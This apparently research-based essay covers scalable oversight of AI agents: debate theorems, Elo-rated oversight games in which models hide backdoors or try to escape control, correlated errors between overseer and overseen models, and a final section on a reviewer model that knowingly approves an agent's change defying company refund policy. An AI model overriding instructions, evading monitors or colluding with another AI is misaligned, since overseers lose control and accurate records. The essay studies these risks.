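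Debate is mainly a way of training models. Once training is over, Irving and colleagues would let the agent answer without a debate. To save human time, they would also train a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and let it decide most of the training debates. An agent trained this way may well write better refund code, but the training can't stop a bad change once the agent proposes it. To stop one, the company would have to hold a debate about each change before releasing it.

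### What the theorems prove

The case for debate rests partly on theorems about how much a weak judge can learn from two strong debaters. In the original theorem, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. PSPACE is a class of problems that includes working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues regard this as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

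Counting primes shows how the method works. Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice must also say how many there are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge, who until then has only had to add and subtract, checks whether it is prime.

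Because real models have limited computing power, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step it says is wrong, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgments therefore doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

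That number can still be very large. People often disagree, so another version has a debater predict what share of them would accept a step, and checks the prediction against a sample of real judgments. Even when the final answer depends only weakly on any one judgment, the constants in the published protocol require millions of samples for a disputed step. These constants were chosen for a proof and could perhaps be much smaller. The theorems also assume that a person with enough time could have checked the whole written argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgment very accurately.

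Once the models are trained, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the debate but drop the human judge. The company would trust the first model's answer unless the second pointed out a flaw, so this fully automated check would depend on the second model to report flaws.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and others ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a computation consists of s elementary operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the position of one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's answer, which takes log₂ s bits, then the result at that position and its two inputs, which takes three more. The total is at most

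log₂ s + 3 bits.

For about a million operations, the judge must read 23 bits, and doubling the length of the computation adds only one more. But the debaters in this model are again all-powerful, and Alice still has to write out all million results. The theorem bounds how much the judge must read, but not how hard it is for Bob to find the error.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly tells Bob that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which, so he can't win by pointing out the false one. Researchers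 call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also appeared in experiments with debate.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten and hides a flaw again, he will be off by about 1 point. Alice's reward depends on how wrong he is, so hiding the flaw gains her very little.

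The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by doubting their every part. To be sure of winning, Alice needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. They define an argument as ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε.

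In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If there is 5% doubt about each study, there is at most 20% doubt about the conclusion. But if an argument has ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10, and 5% doubt about each part can add up to 50% doubt about the conclusion. Much reasoning about refund code is like this, because one bad branch is enough to pay somebody twice. An agent could make its case more stable by supplying many overlapping tests.

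If an honest argument is unstable, the method rejects it, which is the safer mistake for a company that can wait. The method can also require a lot of computation from Bob, because the amount grows with a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each step. The factor is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the error.

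Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that the two models may not be equally able, and that both may be untruthful. They show that a single untrusted model can sometimes prove its case to a much weaker verifier. This works, for example, when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the underlying judgments were wrong. If it would take errors in more than 1% of the judgments to change the result, then a wrong result means at least that many are wrong, and a random check of 300 judgments has about a 95% chance of finding an error. Their protocols are more complicated, partly because later questions can depend on earlier answers, but they rely on the same kind of spot check.

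The claim that the company treats foreign customers fairly on the whole might meet this condition, since it rests on thousands of cases. The claim that the refund code never pays twice does not, because one faulty line can make it false and a spot check would probably miss that line. A critic that looks for the faulty line is much more useful in this case, as long as the company doesn't reward the critic for approvals and the critic doesn't share the agent's mistaken belief that an accepted payment is a completed one.

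### Oversight as a rated game

The theorems leave open how large a gap real overseers can handle. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure it by treating oversight as a game. A Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini, usually the more capable of the two, tries to get round it. After many games between different models, each model has a rating as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

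1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when its rating equals the Houdini's, and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating in a game from its general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They model the game rating as flat until a system is good enough to play at all, then rising with general ability, and finally leveling off. They tested this with a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, so greater general ability doesn't help a model that has already discovered this. An overseer can therefore keep up with a far more capable system if the overseer's task is simple enough, which is also why Auto GCAS doesn't need to fly as well as a pilot.

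The four main games are harder. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed in each game when the most capable system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify a secret killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
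| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that a model has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The success rate in Debate looks much better than in the other three games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In all four games, success generally falls as the gap between overseer and overseen widens.

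These figures already assume that the overseers use the best number of steps. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Smaller steps are each easier to oversee, but there are more of them and every one has to succeed. Suppose the last system is 800 points above the first overseer, and game ratings rise point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, so that a Guard is rated 400 points higher than an equally capable Houdini.

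| Steps | Overseer's rating minus its opponent's | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | +200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | +320 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are best here, and even then the chain fails two-thirds of the time. If the overseer had no advantage in the game and the gap were 400 points, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. A longer chain helps only if each overseer has some advantage in its task apart from its capability.

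In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, and the best number of oversight steps rose with the gap in ability between them. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to reviewing refund code, greater ability helped the attacker more. Two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best beyond it. Better attackers were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to notice. Engels and colleagues found that even the strongest attackers didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. This is hard to reconcile with the estimated 10% success rate for oversight, which comes from lines fitted to the results and not from playing out whole chains.

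The percentages are rough, and the models they describe are from 2025 or earlier. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a model that training has made deceptive may behave differently. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, and nobody ran a chain in which one model's success made the next trustworthy. The method seems more useful than the numbers. A company could rate its own reviewer against agents that deliberately write bad refund code, and see whether the reviewer's results get worse as the agents improve.

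The company would also have to repeat the process with each new model. Suppose a chain of overseers has a 5% chance of failing each time, a failure is permanent, and a new model arrives every six months. The chance that the company is still in control drops below one half in about seven years.

### An overseer without goals

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of AI overseer, called Scientist AI. Most proposals for recursive supervision use one agent to watch another, but Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only explain what it observes and answer questions about it. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true and how uncertain that estimate is.

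As an overseer, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability was too high. At the payment company, it might estimate a 3% chance that a change would pay someone twice. If the company allowed no more than 1%, the rule would block the change. The system would have nothing to gain from approving the change or pleasing the agent. In this respect it would differ from the agent more than another company's model would, although it and the agent might have learned from much the same data.

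Having no goals doesn't make Scientist AI's estimates accurate. If it had learned the same mistaken idea about retries as the agent, it might honestly report a risk of 0.1%. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit. It is also uncertain whether a system that became very good at prediction would remain without goals. Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which puts him closer to Christiano than to those who hope checking will be easy. Scientist AI was a research plan when he launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, and the first task was to show that the method works.

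### When the gap is too large to judge

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political institutions rely on the people in charge and the people they govern having roughly comparable minds. A central bank knows more about money than the legislators who oversee it, but with help from their own economists, the legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still check inflation and replace its leaders. All three checks, however, require someone who can judge the bank's performance independently. Rost calls a gap in capability radical once overseers can no longer judge performance well enough. At that point the checks begin to fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

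The payment company can read the reviewer's records, ask it for reasons and replace it with another model. If nobody at the company could tell good refund code from bad, the records and reasons would mean little to them, and they wouldn't know when to replace the reviewer. They could still judge by results, though customers are more likely to complain about a missing refund than about a double one. Rost also objects to judging by results, because a sufficiently capable system could anticipate and influence the measures its overseers use.

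Rost's argument is about a superintelligent system with political authority over people, and it applies less well to narrower jobs. The company's spending limit, for instance, works whether or not anyone understands the code. Rost also distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if all of it were visible. Debate is meant to help with the second kind by reducing a long argument to one step that a person can judge. This works only if the argument can be divided into such steps, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed in 2023. Nobody knows whether the reasoning of a far more capable system could always be divided this way.

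An AI overseer about as capable as the agent might restore the comparability that Rost says oversight needs, at least between those two systems. But the company's staff would then face the same gap with the overseer. Rost examines only a single system in authority and doesn't settle whether several systems checking one another would do better. Several systems could at least keep one system's failure from disabling every check, unless they all misread the refund code in the same way.

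## How often overseer and overseen fail on the same cases

Suppose the payment company's agent gets 1% of its changes wrong, and the reviewer misjudges 5% of all changes, approving faulty ones or blocking sound ones. Of 10,000 changes, 100 are faulty. If the reviewer's failures are independent of the agent's, it approves 5 of them. If the reviewer tends to misread the same code as the agent, it approves more, possibly all 100.

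### The joint failure rate

Let A equal 1 when the agent errs and 0 otherwise, and let R do the same for the reviewer. The agent errs with probability p₁ and the reviewer with probability p₂. The product AR equals 1 only when both err, so its average is the joint failure rate. The covariance of A and R is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

cov(A, R) = P(both err) − p₁p₂

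The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

At the payment company, the first term is 0.05%. The square root is about 2.17%, so a correlation of 0.1 adds roughly 0.22 percentage points and brings the total to about 0.27%. The reviewer then approves 27 of the 100 faulty changes instead of 5. When errors are rare, p₁p₂ is so small that even a correlation of 0.1, weak by the standards of most fields, adds much more than p₁p₂ to the total. With these error rates, ρ can't rise above about 0.44, because at that point the reviewer approves every faulty change.

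The reviewer's overall error rate is a poor guide to how often it fails on the same cases as the agent. A reviewer that approved everything would misjudge only the 1% of changes that are faulty, so its error rate would be a fifth of the current reviewer's. But its errors would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the agent's, because it would miss every faulty change.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

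Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone asked one language model to check another. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most programs give. The method would be very reliable if the programs failed independently, and for years many engineers assumed they would.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with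 those of another program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair of programs, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed on. As a checker for version 8, version 20 would have been right on more than 99.9% of all inputs but wrong on every input where version 8 was wrong. The two programs may sometimes have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing them would still have revealed an error.

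The students hadn't copied from one another, but they made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in pure mathematics but unsafe when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. Compilers and tests may also remove random slips but leave the misconceptions that people share.

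Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said it used a casual programming process and too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which testers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

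Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which would have made those programs less diverse. A group led by NASA then ran the same analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

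Knight and Leveson seem to have been right about independence. Whether a better process would reduce the overlap is a separate question, and they agreed that it needed controlled experiments. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as debatable. Lyu had been one of Knight and Leveson's original critics.

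Redundancy still reduced failures in the experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about one. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly concluded that diversity clearly brings some improvement, that the size of the improvement is disputed, and that nobody should assume independence. Since the programmers in the experiment were all human, its result is also a reason not to assume that two human reviewers will catch each other's mistakes.

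### Some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together without any contact between the people who wrote them. Imagine every programmer who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on it. An input with a high θ is a hard one. If a company picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

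P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the joint failure rate we would see if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rare, so independent work doesn't produce independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a plausible distribution of difficulty, assumed rather than measured, in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. Under the assumed distribution, reaching that rate took seventeen programs.

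The same mechanism can produce the payment company's correlation of 0.1. Suppose a tenth of all changes touch the code that retries failed refunds. The agent gets 10% of those wrong and makes no errors elsewhere. The reviewer misjudges 27% of the retry changes and about 2.6% of the others, which comes to about 5% overall. Among the retry changes, their errors are independent. But both err on 0.27% of all changes, because both make more errors on retry changes.

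This also suggests how to do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to forced diversity, where designers require the versions to use different methods instead of merely keeping the teams apart. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂).

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood found in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that this is theoretically possible for redundant hardware too.

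Suppose the company replaces its reviewer with a program that runs each change against a simulated bank. The program misjudges only 1% of retry changes but about 5.4% of other changes, so its overall error rate is still 5%. The joint failure rate falls to 0.01%, or one change in 10,000, which is a fifth of what independence predicts. Auto GCAS benefits in much the same way from relying on terrain data instead of a pilot's eyes.

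It is hard to know in advance that two methods have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way of dividing methods among versions for some systems that need only one version to work. The payment company has a system of this kind, because a faulty change gets through only if both the agent and the reviewer fail. For systems that need two out of three versions to work, they found no simple rule that didn't depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice.

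Improving the two systems can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off in debugging, where testing makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. The payment company could face a stronger version of this problem if it trains its agent on the reviewer's verdicts. Of the 100 faulty changes, the reviewer catches 73 and approves 27. If the agent learns to avoid all but 3 of the 73 that the reviewer catches, 30 faulty changes remain. The agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.3%, but the reviewer now approves 27 of every 30 faulty changes, and customers receive as many wrong refunds as before.

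### A floor that extra layers can't lower

Companies often respond to an unreliable check by adding another one. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much this helps when common-cause failures are possible. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable all of them, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n reviewers misses a share m of faulty changes, the share that all of them miss is about

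βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ.

Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of faulty changes and β is 0.1.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

The second reviewer helps a lot, the third helps a little, and the fourth adds almost nothing. The first term, βm, doesn't contain n, so it sets a floor of 0.5% however many reviewers the company adds. If the reviewers all rely on an old document that is wrong about how the bank handles duplicate payments, a fifth reviewer with the same document will make the same mistake. Correcting the document, or letting one reviewer see the bank's actual responses, would lower the floor.

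In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the failure rate also has a floor, and majority voting can raise it. Suppose 60% of possible reviewers would approve a particular faulty change. One reviewer picked at random approves it 60% of the time, a majority of three approves it about 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost certainly approves it. Letting any single reviewer block a change avoids this, but it also blocks more sound changes. If each of three reviewers independently blocks 5% of sound changes, together they block about 14%.

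The beta-factor model is crude. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how versions fail together, since the chance of a shared error probably varies from one input to the next. The same doubt applies to β, and to ρ in the payment example. Both help show how large an effect could be, but a correlation measured on last year's changes may be badly wrong for a new kind of refund.

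### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Writing N versions of a program used to cost roughly N times as much as writing one, so N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun experimenting with them. Language models also make extra reviewers cheap, but how much those reviewers add depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

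Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A language model gives each possible answer a probability. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that two models pick the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies as the original pair would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

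Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions and are always fully confident. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

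A low CAPA score isn't necessarily reassuring. For firm yes-or-no judgments, CAPA gives the same result as an older measure called error consistency, which counts how often both parties are right or both are wrong. At the payment company, a correlation of 0.1 between agent and reviewer would give a score of only about 0.07, yet the reviewer would miss more than five times as many faulty changes as it would if the two failed independently.

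Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine models marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because better models also tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the answers from a Llama model from Meta, although the Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen 41%.

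They also trained stronger models on examples labelled by weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. A weak supervisor seems to be most useful when it has knowledge the student lacks. So even a less capable reviewer could help train the payment company's agent, provided the two make different mistakes.

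The most worrying finding is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty of the kind Eckhardt and Lee described doesn't seem to explain most of the trend, and nobody has established what does. All of these results come from multiple-choice tests, and none shows that similarity itself causes the biased marks or the smaller gains.

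Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. They checked how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. In data from a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, pairs agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with the 13% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In data from Stanford's HELM project, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

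Agreement expected from random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared the ratings with human ones for part of the set. The models tended to err in the same direction there too.

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they had the same developer, by an estimated 6.6 percentage points in the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points in HELM. In the résumé data, the estimate was too uncertain to establish an effect. Having the same base architecture added an estimated 7.6 points in the Hugging Face data. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the combined estimated increase was 13.5 points in HELM, about six times the effect of a shared developer there, and 5 points in the Hugging Face data.

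Buying the reviewer from another developer probably helps, as henryaj and DeBardeleben suggest, but in these figures most of the agreement remains. In HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, not how often both err. The difference matters for a reviewer that solves the problem itself and compares answers. If both models err on 0.27% of changes and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses the errors in 0.16% of changes and exposes the rest. The payment reviewer only approves or blocks changes, so it has no separate answer to compare. If it approves a faulty change, the money goes out whatever its reasons were.

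### Copies of one model

Running the same reviewer several times is the easiest way to add layers of review. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same change can give different verdicts. Repeated runs can therefore remove some chance errors, but not the errors every copy makes. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of faulty changes, and 4 of those 5 percentage points come from these shared errors. In the beta-factor model, β is then 0.8, and adding copies can't bring the miss rate below 4%.

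A variant of a model is not much better than a copy as an overseer. In HELM, a Llama model that handles images and its text-only relative agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this kind of failure is hard to spot because it looks like successful confirmation. Five copies that approve the double refund produce the same record as five reviewers that correctly found nothing wrong. The institute suggests treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or unfamiliar case as a possible warning sign, and using other methods, such as rules or human review, alongside models.

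The models that Goel and Kim studied date from 2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. If the trend toward similar mistakes continued, oversight could get weaker even as results improved. Suppose the payment agent's error rate falls to 0.1% and the reviewer's to 0.5%, while their correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The joint failure rate drops from 0.27% to about 0.07%, so customers see about a quarter as many wrong refunds. But the reviewer now approves about two-thirds of the agent's faulty changes, up from about a quarter. A company that tracked only complaints would conclude that its reviewer had improved.

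### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Shared failures can begin in alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI models safe and have them behave as intended. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined seven of these techniques to see how many weaknesses the techniques share.

Three of the methods train a model on feedback, which can be people's ratings, ratings from another AI system that follows written principles, or labels from a weaker supervisor. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The other methods are debate, iterated amplification and Scientist AI.

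Dung and Mai ask whether each technique is liable to fail under seven conditions. "Cost" means developers won't accept the expense or loss of performance that safety requires. "Jumps" are extreme or sudden increases in capability. "Deception" means a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, and "collusion" means AI systems cooperate against the people relying on them. "Spread" is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code produces bad behaviour elsewhere. "Checking" means judging work is not much easier than doing it. "Generalisation" means good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

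| Technique | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
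| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique is liable to fail under that condition. The three feedback methods, which also take the fewest resources to use, have nearly identical rows. If the payment company's agent learned from human feedback and its reviewer from AI feedback, they would share five of the seven weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Every technique here except Scientist AI, including these two, is liable to fail if good behaviour generalises badly.

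Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable even by their own account. They write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks the technique as having neither problem. They also count capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has only a question mark there.

A table like this can show where to look for a common cause. It can't supply a value for β or ρ, because it doesn't include how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails under it. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to a jump in capability but fail at very different capability levels, so one would still work after the other had failed. Matching rows are a good reason to test two safeguards together before relying on them. Different rows are weaker evidence that the safeguards will fail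 separately, since seven conditions can't cover every shared weakness.

### Measuring it on the agent's own errors

The payment company needs to know how often its reviewer misses errors in changes that its agent actually got wrong, and it can't get that rate from these figures. The rate already includes the effect of any correlation between their errors, so the company doesn't need a theory of how similar the reviewer and agent are. For models that grade other models, Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each pair separately against answers known to be correct.

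The company has to find those errors without the reviewer's help. If it counted only the faults that the reviewer had blocked, the miss rate would always be zero. Customer complaints are a better source, though customers probably under-report double refunds. Thoroughly examining randomly chosen changes avoids both problems but is slow. If the agent errs on 1% of changes, an engineer who examines 20 random changes a day will find about one error a week, so finding a hundred would take about two years.

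Even 20 errors are often enough to distinguish a tolerable reviewer from a bad one, though too few to measure a reviewer's miss rate precisely. Suppose the engineer has found 20 of the agent's errors after 100 working days. A reviewer that misses 5% of such errors would be expected to miss one of the 20, and would miss four or more less than 2% of the time. A reviewer that misses 27% would be expected to miss about five.

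Planting faults is much quicker, and the company could test the reviewer on hundreds in a day. But the tester can only plant faults they think of, and the important ones are those that neither the tester nor the reviewer would think of. The company could compare the reviewer's miss rate on planted faults with its miss rate on the agent's real ones. If the real ones get past the reviewer far more often, it probably shares a blind spot with the agent. The reviewer could also have noticed a fault and approved it anyway, which would be a problem of motive rather than shared error.

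The company can use the same collection of errors to choose which check to add. It could test the faults the reviewer missed against a model from another developer, an engineer who hasn't seen them, and the rule that allows one payout per approved request. If the other model catches 3 of 27, the engineer 12 and the rule 20, the rule is the best second layer for this agent, even though it doesn't analyze code. This would also fairly test whether the company needs a human to catch faults, as opposed to needing one for responsibility or legitimacy. The answer could change when either model is updated, so the company would have to keep collecting errors.

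Some errors will escape the engineer as well as both models, so they won't appear in the collection, and the measured miss rate is probably too low. The company can reduce this problem by also comparing its payments with customer service's list of approved refunds at the end of each month.

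## Whether AI overseers side with the systems they oversee

The payment company's measured miss rate counts every faulty change the reviewer approves, whatever the reason. Usually the reviewer will have missed the fault, but it could also notice the fault and approve the change anyway.

Suppose the company tells the agent to delay refunds by two weeks for customers who never complain. The agent objects and writes code that pays everyone promptly. The reviewer is supposed to block any change that doesn't do what the company asked for. It sees exactly what the agent did, but approves the change because it thinks customers should have their money. Many people would sympathise, but the company has lost control of its refund policy, and its records show an ordinary approval.

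In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this reviewer has epistemic access but lacks fitting intentions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies published by Anthropic, notes that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. More time and better tests would help only the first kind of reviewer. A second copy of the reviewer might correct a chance slip, but it would probably share the preference. In Tirole's model of collusion, the worker has to offer something in return, but here the agent doesn't, because both systems already favour the same outcome.

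A low error rate gives little protection against this. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of ordinary faults and knowingly approves every change of the kind just described, and that these make up one in 1,000 faulty changes. Its overall miss rate is then about 5.1%. A sample of 20 faulty changes has a 2% chance of including one of this kind, and a test with planted honest mistakes would include none. The proportion of these changes can also rise suddenly, because an agent that objects to a policy can act on its objection every time the policy comes up, whereas the rate of honest mistakes tends to stay about the same from month to month.

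A reviewer's written reasoning may show that it saw the fault, but Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the verdict. A better test keeps the case the same and changes something that should be irrelevant, such as the name of the agent or what will happen to it afterwards. If the reviewer objects to one version and approves the other, it was able to see the fault, and something other than the evidence changed its verdict.

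### When a model judges its own work

Early evidence of favouritism came from models that grade text. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 recognises its own writing and found a link between recognising it and preferring it, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Such a preference isn't necessarily a bias, because a stronger model may write better answers.

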